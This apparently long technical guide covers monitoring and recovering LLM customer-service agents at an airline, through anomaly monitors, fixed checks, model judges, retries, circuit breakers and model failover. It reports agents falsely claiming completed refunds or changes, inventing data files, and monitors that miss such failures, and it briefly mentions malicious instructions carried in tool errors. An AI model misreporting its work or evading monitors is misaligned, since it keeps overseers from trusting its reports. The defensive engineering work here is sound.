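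*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because the errors in its data arose naturally. Agent teams running on five models worked through 200 puzzles modelled on escape rooms. The software had the right answer to every step, so it could label each action without a person or a language model. Ma and colleagues tried 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about 20% of which were wrong.

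| What the detector learned from | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a language model with a prompt | 0.60 |
| Correct actions only | 0.70 |
| Data with 5% of the errors labelled | 0.80 |
| Data with every action labelled | 0.88 |

This is discouraging for detectors that learn only from normal runs, one of which scored 0.42, worse than guessing. But labelling just 5% of the errors in the training data, about 135, improved detection a lot. The airline has 200 failed runs a day, so a few days of careful labelling might be enough to find out whether it gets a similar improvement.

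Errors in long-range planning were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51. When one error led to others, detectors were slightly worse at catching the original than at catching a similar error on its own, but they usually caught errors in the middle of the chain more easily. Detectors therefore tend to flag the consequences of a mistake before its cause, which causes delay. Performance also depended on the agents' model. One language-model detector's AUROC varied by nearly 0.38 between models, so the airline should retest its detector whenever it changes the agent's model. The language-model detectors also cost about 100 times as much to run as the conventional ones.

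MAADBench is limited too, because its puzzles are artificial and it tests whether detectors can spot a wrong action, not whether they can predict that a run will fail. The same puzzles probably appear in both the training and test data, which would favour detectors trained on labelled data.

The airline should begin with rules for refunds and cancellations, since it already knows which actions are dangerous and the rules need no training data. Once it has several thousand runs with verdicts from its records, it should next consider a monitor like PrefixGuard. A trained auditor makes more sense where a person will review the alarm and wants to know which step to look at.

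| Family | Labels and data needed | Cost per step | How early it warns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of normal runs (Trajectory Guard, OAT) | About 100 to 6,000 successful runs, plus some failures to set Trajectory Guard's threshold | 7 to 32 ms per run; about a second if a stand-in model has to supply activations | Unknown, as neither has live results | Failures that look normal; it may also flag rare but valid requests |
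| Monitors trained on outcomes (PrefixGuard) | Final verdicts on thousands of runs | One update of a small network | On customer service, with 17% to 55% of the run left on average | Failures that the verdicts miss; untested on new tasks and agents |
| Trained auditors (TrajAD, AgentForesight) | 2,300 to 63,000 runs with the bad step marked, many with inserted errors | One call to a 4- or 7-billion-parameter model | At the mistake or soon after, never before it | Mistakes unlike those in training; the exact step in 40% or more of failing runs |
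| Markov chains (ProbGuard) | An expert's list of states, and at least 30 runs per scenario | Under 50 ms | Before the forbidden state, by anything from a moment to many steps | Dangers outside the listed states, and the effects of earlier history |
| Written rules (AgentSpec) | No runs, but an expert to write each rule | Milliseconds | Just before the action | Anything that no rule covers |

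## Setting alarms and combining monitors, fixed checks and model judges

A detector gives each step a score, but the airline still has to decide which score raises an alarm and what happens next. If the threshold is too low, staff spend too much time reviewing healthy runs, and if it is too high, the alarm comes only after the agent has issued the refund. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) covers the process from scoring steps to repairing failing runs, using 2,823 recorded runs from three agent frameworks, with three small open-weight models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

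### Adding up small warnings

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. After each step, a small network predicts the next one: its text, how certain the model is of its words, and facts such as which tool it calls and how long the call takes. The prediction error is the step's surprise. One surprising step means little, because a rare ticket can produce an odd tool reply in a healthy run. A failing run often produces a series of steps that are each only slightly odd. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up:

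S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the surprise at step t, measured in standard deviations above the healthy average, and k is an allowance that the formula subtracts at every step. Ordinary steps lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of them can't offset high surprise later. The table shows an invented run with k at 0.5 and the threshold at 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
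|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise z | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

The jump at step 3 fades by itself. From step 6 the agent starts repeating lookups, and the sum passes 4 at step 10, two steps before a refund at step 12. No step scores above 1.8, so an alarm for single steps above 2 would never go off. With k at 1, the sum would reach only 1.8 by step 10. With k at zero, the alarm would go off at step 7, but the sum would also drift upwards in healthy runs and cause false alarms.

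Dubey keeps separate sums for the text, the certainty and the actions, and uses the highest, because averaging them would dilute a problem that shows up in only one. In simulations, this arrangement mattered more than the choice of network. A conventional recurrent network outperformed Dubey's once it had the same separate sums.

### Setting the threshold from healthy runs

Documentation from SAS, a statistics software company, describes the classical method. An engineer picks k and the threshold so that the average wait for an alarm is long while a process is normal and short after it shifts. That suits a factory line that runs for months, but an agent's run lasts about 20 steps, so the airline needs to know what share of healthy runs raise any alarm.

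Dubey therefore takes healthy runs that were not used in training, records the highest value the sum reaches in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these peaks exceed it. With 200 healthy runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, ten peaks lie above the threshold. Using the peak of each whole run applies the 5% limit to runs rather than to steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of healthy 20-step runs would raise at least one.

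The false-alarm budget holds only for runs that resemble the sample. Dubey mostly worked with a 5% budget, but in one comparison on live runs, the monitor raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. *E-valuator*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how to turn any such score into an alarm rule with a provable limit on false alarms. Presumably that proof also requires new runs to resemble earlier ones.

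The sample must also contain only successful runs. If the airline assumes that every run without a complaint succeeded, the sample will include most of its 2% of failures. If those runs had the highest peaks, they would take up to two-fifths of a 5% budget and push the threshold too high. The airline can avoid this by first checking each run against the booking and payment records.

### What the monitor caught on live runs

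Dubey injected several kinds of failure into live runs and measured how often the monitor noticed. The ranges cover up to nine datasets.

| Failure | Share of failing runs detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
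| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in an agent's actions much better than errors in the content the agent reads. Extra signals, such as whether a result is relevant to the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%, but the monitor still can't detect a wrong number that looks plausible. In ATBench, the set of safety trajectories, it flagged 51% of runs with over-privileged actions and 4% of those with inaccurate information. It also missed gradual changes in an agent's goals.

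A monitor calibrated on one model can be useless on another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen 2.5 7B and then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, which did the same tasks with the same tools. On Llama, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. Fitting the monitor takes 1.7 seconds, so most of the work is collecting and verifying new healthy runs. When the airline changes its model, it should ignore the monitor's alarms until it has recalibrated the monitor.

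A monitor that ranks runs well may still catch few failures at its alarm threshold. On the collection of runs built for AgentForesight, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures with false alarms capped at 5%, about what random flagging would achieve. In 61% of those failures, the run ended within three steps of the mistake, before the monitor's sum could build up.

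These results are weaker than the detection rate of 0.71, at a 5% false-alarm budget, given in the abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. That figure comes from a simulator that wrote the step signals directly, with no language model involved, although the abstract gives it immediately after describing the 2,823 recorded runs. Dubey designed each failure's signature into the simulated signals and says in the full paper that no claim about deployment is based on them.

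The monitor had even more trouble detecting failures that nobody had injected. Of 30 runs at a high temperature, 11 failed. The monitor ranked the failing runs as less suspicious than the healthy ones more often than not, and it caught one of three fabrications. Seven of the failing runs stopped without giving an answer. A five-line check for a last step that was empty or contained only a tool call caught all seven and flagged no healthy runs.

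### Checks with a definite answer

That short program is a fixed check. It needs no threshold or sample of healthy runs because it tests a condition that is either true or false. Dubey wrote three more. The first recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. The second, the coverage check, confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. The third compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return.

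On one set of live runs, recomputing totals caught 60% of failures, and adding the coverage check raised this to 96%. Neither flagged any of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 healthy runs (17%). Dubey had written the checks after reading failures from this set, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. On that set, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures without the coverage check and 93% with it, and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. On runs with a new model, Llama 3.1 8B, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. The check on the form of tool results flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of corrupted content, nearly always within one step.

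The tasks suited these checks, since the answers contained totals and Dubey knew which calls each task needed. The airline can recompute a refund such as Ben's £110 just as easily. An open-ended request is harder to check because the harness first has to work out which calls the request needs. The booking tool's false success would pass all three checks, since the amounts are right, the call is in the log, and the reply has its usual form.

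The harness can read the booking back with the kind of check that *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes. The check is read-only and returns true, false or unknown. The "unknown" answer is necessary because some systems take a few seconds to show a change, and returning "false" too early could lead the agent to send the same change twice.

Fixed checks can also compare an action with a company's policy before the tool carries it out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on tau2-bench's airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error. Adding four checks raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain.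 In a task where a customer lies to get a cancellation, the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the checks and at most once in 16 without them.

Nearly all the benefit came from one check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct. A check on baggage allowances was right in only two of its 42 refusals. A fixed check gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong, so the airline has to audit each check separately. Checks also add little where tools already enforce the policy, as in the retail tasks, where they made no significant difference.

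Writing the checks by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract them from the written policy. On the airline tasks, the share of changes that broke the policy rules covered by the test fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, partly because the agent made only a third as many changes. Task success also rose. But the extracted rules were not safe to use unchecked. In one trial without any verification, eight of 14 airline rules could never work. A retail rule blocked every tool, including those that identify customers, until the customer had been identified.

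Even the finished airline rules wrongly blocked some cabin upgrades that the policy allows on basic economy tickets. Yu and colleagues look for such mistakes by applying the rules to recordings of successful runs and counting the calls the rules would have blocked. The airline can do this before it enforces a rule.

### What model judges see and miss

A fixed check can't easily test whether a reply answers the customer's question. A team can instead use a judge, a language model that reads a run and decides whether something has gone wrong. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy cases. The comparison between the monitor and the fixed checks used a different sample, so the judge's 55% and the monitor's 54% aren't enough to conclude that the two are equally good.

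The monitor and the judge miss different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent's goal had drifted but only 18% of cases with corrupted content, while the monitor caught all of the corrupted content in the same dataset. That is a reason to use both, but the judge has to be accurate enough. Dubey originally assumed a judge that caught 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. In a simulation where the monitor decided when to consult that judge, the system achieved 82% of the detection that judging every step would have provided. With the measured rates, this fell to 43%.

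A model judge's performance depends heavily on what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a scripted agent at a simulated refund desk, then had a 14-billion-parameter model judge both versions. When the model read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 33% of clean runs. It also flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. These flags don't show that it detected the faults, because its input was identical for the matching clean runs and it flagged those exactly as often.

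The same model did far better when it received every step and was told to check each one. It caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs, although with so few clean runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. It was less reliable at checking replies. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentioned. The judge caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

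Mohammadi's results help explain why the judges in Advani's study were so bad at recognising false claims of completion. Giving the best judge the full task specification did not help, and its AUROC went from 0.640 to 0.632. A judge can be good at checking whether an agent followed a procedure but poor at checking whether the agent's last message is true, so the airline should compare claims of completion with the tool log and the records.

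Tests with inserted faults also overstate the judge's accuracy. When Mohammadi let a model drive the agent, a similar step-checking judge flagged only six of the 13 failed runs, and it also flagged four of the 47 that passed. Taking a majority vote of three answers from the judge tripled the cost with no measurable gain, because the judge mostly missed the same errors each time.

### How many alarms would be false

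If the monitor performed at the airline as it did on Dubey's live runs, each day it would catch 108 of the 200 failures (54%) and raise false alarms on 1,666 of the 9,800 healthy runs (17%). About one alarm in 16 would point to a real failure. For half of the alarms to do so at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag no more than 1.1% of healthy runs.

| Layer | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day |
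|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 108 | 1,666 |
| Model judge, used once per run | 110 | About 510, but anywhere from 200 to 1,300 fits the data |
| Fixed check on totals | 120 | None seen, but up to about 450 possible |
| The same, with the coverage check | 192 | None seen, but up to about 450 possible |

The last two rows show that a clean record on 63 runs proves little. By an exact version of the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, or about 450 false alarms a day. The airline can settle this quickly by running the checks silently on live traffic. If they flag none of 3,000 runs that staff have confirmed as healthy, the rate is probably below 0.1%, or ten false alarms a day.

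The judge's row assumes one verdict per run, and a verdict after every step would raise many more false alarms. The column for correct alarms is less reliable, because the airline's failures differ from Dubey's. Almost half of the airline's failures are false claims, which the monitor would probably miss.

Requiring two layers to agree sharply reduces false alarms. If the judge read only the runs that the monitor flags, and the two made mistakes independently, about 59 correct alarms and 87 false ones would remain, and the judge would read fewer than 1,800 runs a day instead of 10,000. But the airline would then miss 141 of its 200 failures, and probably more, because the two layers tend to catch different kinds of failure. It makes more sense to let each fixed check raise an alarm by itself and to require agreement only from the layers with many false alarms.

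### Checking before an action or after the run

A check that runs before an action can block it, but the customer has to wait. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues found that a run took an average of 20.1 seconds with no checks and 21.3 seconds with fixed rules. The rules take microseconds, so most of the extra time probably came from the agent replanning after a refusal. When a language model reviewed each proposed change instead, the average rose to 37.1 seconds, with 347 extra model calls in 250 runs and no significant difference in task success.

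Checking afterwards adds no delay. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's logs and traces separately from the live run. Statistical detectors that need little computation flag unusual sessions, a more compute-intensive analysis evaluates those sessions, and a closer check covers individual tool calls. The service may report a problem quickly, but it can't hold back a refund while the analysis runs.

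Google Cloud also offers a service that can block an agent's tool calls. A language model compares each proposed call with the customer's request and with rules written in plain English. One sample rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the service rejects an $89 refund. A fixed rule could enforce that limit faster and more predictably, but a model is better suited to questions such as whether the customer agreed to a cancellation fee.

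OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the agent wait for a check when the cost or risk of going ahead is too high, and running the check in parallel when speed matters more. It also recommends putting a check next to the tool that causes the side effect. In OpenAI's software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the last, so an agent in the middle could issue a refund without going through either check.

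The team also has to decide what happens when a check breaks. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, so a bug in a check doesn't stop legitimate work. OpenAI recommends the opposite for sensitive cybersecurity actions and refuses them if the review times out. The airline could let lookups through but hold refunds and cancellations. A possible arrangement of all the layers follows.

| When | What runs | What an alarm does |
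|---|---|---|
| Before a refund, cancellation or change | Fixed checks on eligibility, amount and earlier refunds | Blocks the action and tells the agent why |
| During the run | The monitor | Triggers an extra lookup of the booking |
| Before the last message | A comparison of the message with the tool log and the records | Holds the message and starts a repair |
| After the run | A judge on the runs that the monitor flagged | Adds the run to a queue for review |

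The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, which is fast enough to block actions, but too many of its alarms are false to use it that way. An alarm could instead trigger an extra lookup, which does no harm when the alarm is wrong, and 1,774 lookups a day would cost very little.

### Repairing a flagged run

Dubey also tested what to do after an alarm. The fixed checks had flagged 55 runs with wrong answers. In each run, the software returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue live. A new attempt may succeed by luck, so the control was a rollback with no added information. Dubey compared this with five kinds of help and repeated each three times. The table shows the control and four of the five.

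| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the check that had failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The details of the error, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

After Dubey corrected for making five comparisons, naming the failed check was the only kind of help that clearly beat the control. It isn't obvious why it worked so well, but the agents weren't just copying an answer. Of the 55 detailed messages, 26 contained the correct total, yet agents that received them recovered no more often than those that got only the name of the check.

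Across all 120 runs, the repair raised task success from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs. The monitor would have sent 17% of the correct runs back for another attempt, and some of those attempts might have produced wrong answers.

In a separate test with 25 live runs and five types of failure, the monitor's alarms led to a successful repair only when the agent had drifted from its goal, in four of five such runs. Retrying did little when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same broken result. The alarms still saved time by ending loops after 10 steps instead of 30.

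In these experiments, no refund or cancellation had happened before a rollback. The airline could therefore start with the 90 runs a day in which its agent claims to have made a change it never attempted. No record has changed in those runs, so the harness can safely return the agent to the step before its last message, with a note that the check failed because the log contains no call to the booking tool. If the 45% recovery rate held, about 40 of these runs would recover each day.

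## Retrying, cutting off and switching to a backup

Returning an agent to an earlier step can correct its reasoning, but it won't fix a broken service. When a tool, a memory store or the model itself stops responding, the harness can retry the call, stop calling the service for a while, or switch to a backup. It should normally try them in that order, because a retry takes few resources and switching brings its own risks.

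### Retrying a failed call

A retry makes sense only if the fault may have cleared. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends classifying each failure before responding to it. Retrying is worthwhile when a model provider is overloaded or a service is briefly unavailable, but after an authentication error, an invalid input or a refused permission, the same call will fail in the same way.

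Suppose each step of a 20-step run has a 1% chance of hitting a fault that ends the run. Without retries, 0.99^20, or 82%, of runs finish. If the harness retries once, and the second attempt has its own independent 1% chance of failing, a step fails once in 10,000 times and 99.8% of runs finish. At 10,000 runs a day, the retry cuts broken runs from about 1,800 to 20. Retrying doesn't help when a fault persists, because the second attempt also fails. If half of the faults persist, about 90% of runs finish.

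Waiting before a retry gives the fault time to clear. AWS recommends exponential backoff with full jitter, in which the maximum wait doubles after each failure and the harness waits a random time below that maximum. With a starting limit of one second, the harness waits up to one second, then up to two, then up to four. Without the randomness, all the runs that hit the same brief outage would retry at the same moment and might overload the service again. Rate limits call for longer waits and fewer retries.

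It is better for the harness, rather than the model, to make these retries because the harness can send exactly the same request. But if a refund or cancellation times out, the harness has to check the outside record before it repeats the request.

Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose the job queue, the agent framework and the model provider's client library each make three attempts. Each attempt by one layer can trigger three by the next, so one step can produce 27 calls. At one call per step, the airline's agent makes about 139 calls a minute on average. If they all failed, the service could receive up to 3,750 calls a minute when it was least able to handle them.

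Extra traffic like this can prolong an outage. In April 2026 a brief disruption at OpenAI exposed a lack of spare capacity in its login system. According to OpenAI, its own retries, caching and routing then made the overload worse and kept the service from recovering properly. The airline should therefore retry in one layer and switch retries off in the others. AWS also recommends a retry limit for each run and a shared limit across all runs, because thousands of runs can stay within their own limits and still flood a service. A shared limit of 14 retries a minute would cap the airline's extra load at about 10%.

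Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a different kind of retry for slow model calls. If the first request takes too long, the software sends a second one, uses whichever reply arrives first and cancels the other request. This is reasonably safe for a model call, since the reply changes nothing until the harness acts on it, but it would be dangerous for a refund, where both requests might go through. The extra requests also add load when the provider may already be overloaded, so they should count towards the shared limit.

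### How an error reaches the model

When retries run out, the model has to decide whether to try again, correct the call or stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the way an error arrives affects this decision in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment tested six models on 60 invented scenarios, each with a temporary error, an error the model could fix by changing a value, and an error it could do nothing about. When the error appeared only in the tool's result, as it normally does, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. When the researchers instead removed the failed call from the history and described it in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors.

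The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept calling tools after errors it could not fix. It never stopped in 60 trials, even when the note told it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 trials when the failed call stayed in the history and a new user message followed it. Woo and colleagues adopted this arrangement. At 30 points taken from real coding sessions, it raised the share of correct responses from about 21% to 56% with one model and from 23% to 58% with another.

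They then built the arrangement into the software that runs the model, and this software had to recognise errors itself. Success on ToolMaze's explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points with larger ones. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors and the wrong advice for 3.9%. A version that was given the exact type of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On Kraishan's tasks, which include silent faults, the arrangement made no measurable difference.

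In a small test of a coding agent, with only six tasks for each of two models, a data service refused access, and the agent should have stopped and reported this. With the note, it did so after a single request in all 12 runs. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and wrote a file of invented data in 33%. With the other model, it did each in 50% of runs.

These are open models running without random variation, so a leading commercial model may need less help. But the airline can easily apply the main lesson, because it controls its own tools and can label each error as temporary, fixable or final. It should write the note itself instead of copying the tool's raw text into a user message, because Woo and colleagues warn that malicious instructions in an error could carry more authority there. It should never tell the model that a retry is "expected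 to succeed" after a refund call whose outcome is unknown.

Several agent frameworks already give models advice after an error. Google's, for instance, can retry a failed tool up to three times with guidance. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues looked for controlled tests of these features and found none.

### Cutting off a failing service

If a service is down for everyone, each run shouldn't have to go through its own failed retries before calls stop. A circuit breaker counts failures across all runs and, after too many, blocks further calls. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends keeping the breaker's state where every agent can read it, and gives the thresholds below as examples.

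| State | What happens to a call | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker records the result | Opens if 50% of calls fail within 60 seconds, or after five timeouts in a row |
| Open | The harness rejects it immediately or uses a backup | Starts probing after 30 seconds |
| Probing | One test call goes through, and the harness still blocks the rest | Closes if the test succeeds; opens for another 30 seconds if it fails |

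Suppose the airline's fare service receives 30 evenly spaced calls a minute and starts rejecting all of them at 09:00:00. After 30 seconds, half of the calls in the last minute have failed, so the breaker opens. It sends its first test call at 09:01:00 and then one every 30 seconds. The service recovers at 09:04:10, and the test at 09:04:30 succeeds. Not counting retries, the service has rejected about 22 calls, compared with 125 without the breaker, but the agent has gone without the service for 20 seconds after it recovered.

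These thresholds would work badly for refunds. At 2,000 a day, the payment service receives fewer than two refund requests a minute, so a single failure could push the error rate to 100%. Three failures in a row would be a better trigger. The test call also has to be a lookup, because a test refund would move real money. The breaker should ignore errors caused by the request itself, or it could cut off a healthy service because a few customers mistyped their booking codes.

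Salesforce uses a breaker for its model provider. If at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, all traffic goes to a backup, and the breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. The long wait prevents the system from switching back and forth during a partial recovery. Staying on the backup longer than necessary does little harm here, because the backup runs the same model. It would matter more if the backup were an old copy of the fare table.

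A breaker detects only the failures it counts. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. A breaker that counts errors might never have opened, because a poor answer still arrives as a successful reply. The airline has to detect such faults by checking records at the end of runs.

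### Limits on steps, time and spending

Some runs loop even when every service is working. A limit ends such a run whatever the cause, so it is a useful last defence against loops nobody anticipated.

The airline can base its limits on successful runs. If one successful run in 1,000 takes more than 40 steps, a limit of 40 would cut off about ten good runs a day. The time limit should exclude time spent waiting for the customer to type. The spending limit should include every retry and parallel request, which a count of steps would miss. An hourly spending limit across all runs would also help if a fault drove every run up to its own limit.

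A limit can itself leave a task half-done. If the agent cancels Ben's seat on step 40, it has no step left to issue his refund. The harness should block a cancellation unless enough steps, time and money remain to both cancel the seat and issue the refund.

### Backup tools and memory stores

When a tool stays down, AWS recommends trying another tool that does the same job, then offering a reduced service, and finally passing the task to a person. The airline can plan these switches in advance instead of leaving them to the model, because agents in ToolMaze often failed even when a direct substitute was available.

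The harness also has to translate between tools. If the main payment service takes amounts in pounds and the backup takes them in pence, a £110 refund sent to the backup as "110" becomes £1.10. The team should run the same scenarios against the backup, including the end-state checks.

For some tools, the only backup is a read-only copy. If the airline's booking system goes down, the agent could use yesterday's copy to tell a customer what time their flight leaves. It should say how old the information is and must not use the copy to confirm a recent change. The copy would still show the old flight, so the agent might change the booking a second time.

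Agents need a similar plan for when a memory store fails. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP02 Architect fault-tolerant memory stores with redundancy and failover* recommends that agents stop waiting for a store that returns too many errors and use a cache instead. The cache for the current conversation sits inside the running program, while the one for long-term memory holds copies of items that agents often use.

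A cache inside the program disappears if the program crashes, so it protects against a failed store but not a failed server. Cached data can also be out of date. For example, a customer may have received a refund in the hour since the agent cached a note saying they hadn't. The agent can continue the conversation from the cache, but it should read the payment record before it moves any money. AWS also recommends writing down how the agent should behave in each kind of memory failure and regularly testing whether it does.

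### What a backup model needs

The simplest backup is the same model at another host. When a request to OpenAI fails, Salesforce sends it to the same model on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service. It does so even after an authentication error. Retrying with OpenAI would then be pointless, but a second host with different credentials may accept the request. Switching hosts may not help when a content filter blocks the request, as in the runs that crashed in Wang and colleagues' study, because the second host may apply a similar filter.

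Using a different model as the backup protects against more kinds of failure, but more can go wrong during the switch. The harness has to pass on the state of the run as well as the conversation.

| What must carry over | What may happen without it |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including what the customer agreed to | The backup asks again, or acts without consent |
| Tool calls and results, in the backup's format | The provider rejects the request, or the backup repeats the work |
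| Actions with an unknown outcome, and their idempotency keys | The customer receives a second refund |
| Steps, time and money already used | The run gets a fresh allowance |
| Which services are cut off | The backup keeps trying to call them |

Incompatible formats can cause runs to fail. Woo and colleagues found that vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running models, rejected histories from Llama-3.1-8B that contained several tool calls. These rejections contributed to 134 runs ending in errors with one program and 120 with the other.

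The harness can't carry over reasoning that a provider keeps hidden. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) left hidden reasoning out of its model-switching experiments and converted only the visible text and tool calls to the new model's format. So the airline's harness should keep its own record of important facts, such as the refund amount Ana accepted. The backup may also need a different prompt, since the same instruction can work with one model and fail with another, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B.

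### What happens when models switch mid-run

Researchers have measured switches in the middle of a run, though mostly to save money or rescue runs that were going badly. No provider failed in these experiments, and most used coding tasks, so they are indirect evidence for the airline.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with 58,000 runs on 500 software repair tasks. The researchers paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company and tested switching between them at seven points. These ranged from the step by which 5% of the first model's runs on similarly difficult tasks had ended to the step by which half had ended. The results cover only runs that lasted long enough to reach the switch. Changes to the code always carried over to the second model. The table shows success rates for switching to the weaker model, as a system with a cheap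 backup would.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model throughout | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Switch with the full history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Switch with a summary by the weaker model | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Switch with no history | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model throughout | 54.6% | 63.6% |

The weaker model clearly benefited from the history. A summary by the stronger model worked about as well as the full history, but the stronger model can't write one when it is down, so the harness should save the full history after every step.

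An airline might lose more than these figures suggest. Ganz and colleagues also tried 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements gradually, as customers often do. With the Claude models, switching to the weaker one preserved only 31% of the stronger model's advantage, compared with 50% on the coding tasks. Only the last model to act had all the requirements, so its own ability mattered more.

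The timing of the switch also affects success. Li and colleagues switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, on 113 difficult software tasks. When they passed on the history as a log file, 56.6% of tasks succeeded if the switch came 30% of the way through a run, and 67.3% if it came 75% of the way through. Sol alone succeeded on 68.1%. If the airline's provider fails early in a run, before any record has changed, the harness could restart the run on the backup.

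Switching back is less clearly worthwhile. When Ganz and colleagues switched from the weaker model to the stronger one and kept the full history, they recovered less than half of the difference between the two models' success rates on coding tasks. With Claude, abandoning the attempt and starting again was cheaper and more successful. But on tasks where the requirements were given gradually, switching to the stronger model recovered 86% of the difference. They didn't test switching twice in one run, so the cautious choice is to send new runs to the main model once it recovers and let current ones finish on the backup.

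Switching to a stronger backup can also rescue a run that is going badly, even when no service has failed. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) describes a system that moved 254 of 274 simulated household tasks from a small model to a stronger one, typically after eight actions. This rescued 113 tasks that the small model would have failed and spoiled two that it would have completed. In a separate comparison of 75 tasks, the stronger model completed 56 when the switch came three actions before the recommended point and 47 when it came three actions after.

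### A weaker backup can hide its mistakes

A backup can keep the service running while its answers get worse. If the main model fails in 2% of runs and the backup in 6%, an hour on the backup during an outage would produce about 25 failed runs instead of the main model's usual eight. Every request would still return a normal reply, so neither the breaker nor the availability figures would show the problem.

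Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, show why testing the backup alone isn't enough. For every pairing of nine models, they had one model write the earlier replies in a conversation and another write the final one. They compared the result with the second model writing the whole conversation. On an instruction-following test, switching changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in 18 of 72 pairings, while chance alone would produce about four.

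Some models did better when a stronger one had written the earlier turns. In a second test, on questions about a text, some models kept to the previous model's answers instead of rereading the text, even though it was still available. The airline's backup might similarly accept "evening flight confirmed" because the main model wrote it. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a backup before relying on it.

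The airline can reduce the risk further by limiting the backup to answering questions and making simple changes, and leaving refunds for the main model or a staff member. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* describes comparing the quality of results after recovery with their quality before the failure. AWS's guidance on automated response recommends telling users when quality has dropped. The airline should also calibrate its monitor in advance on the backup's healthy runs.

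### When the backup fails too

A backup needs enough capacity to take over. On 19 July 2026, cloud maintenance disabled a regional copy of a database that OpenAI used to identify users. The remaining databases couldn't handle the load. As requests slowed, caches became less effective, which sent more traffic to the databases. According to OpenAI, its failover system did not automatically move enough traffic out of the region.

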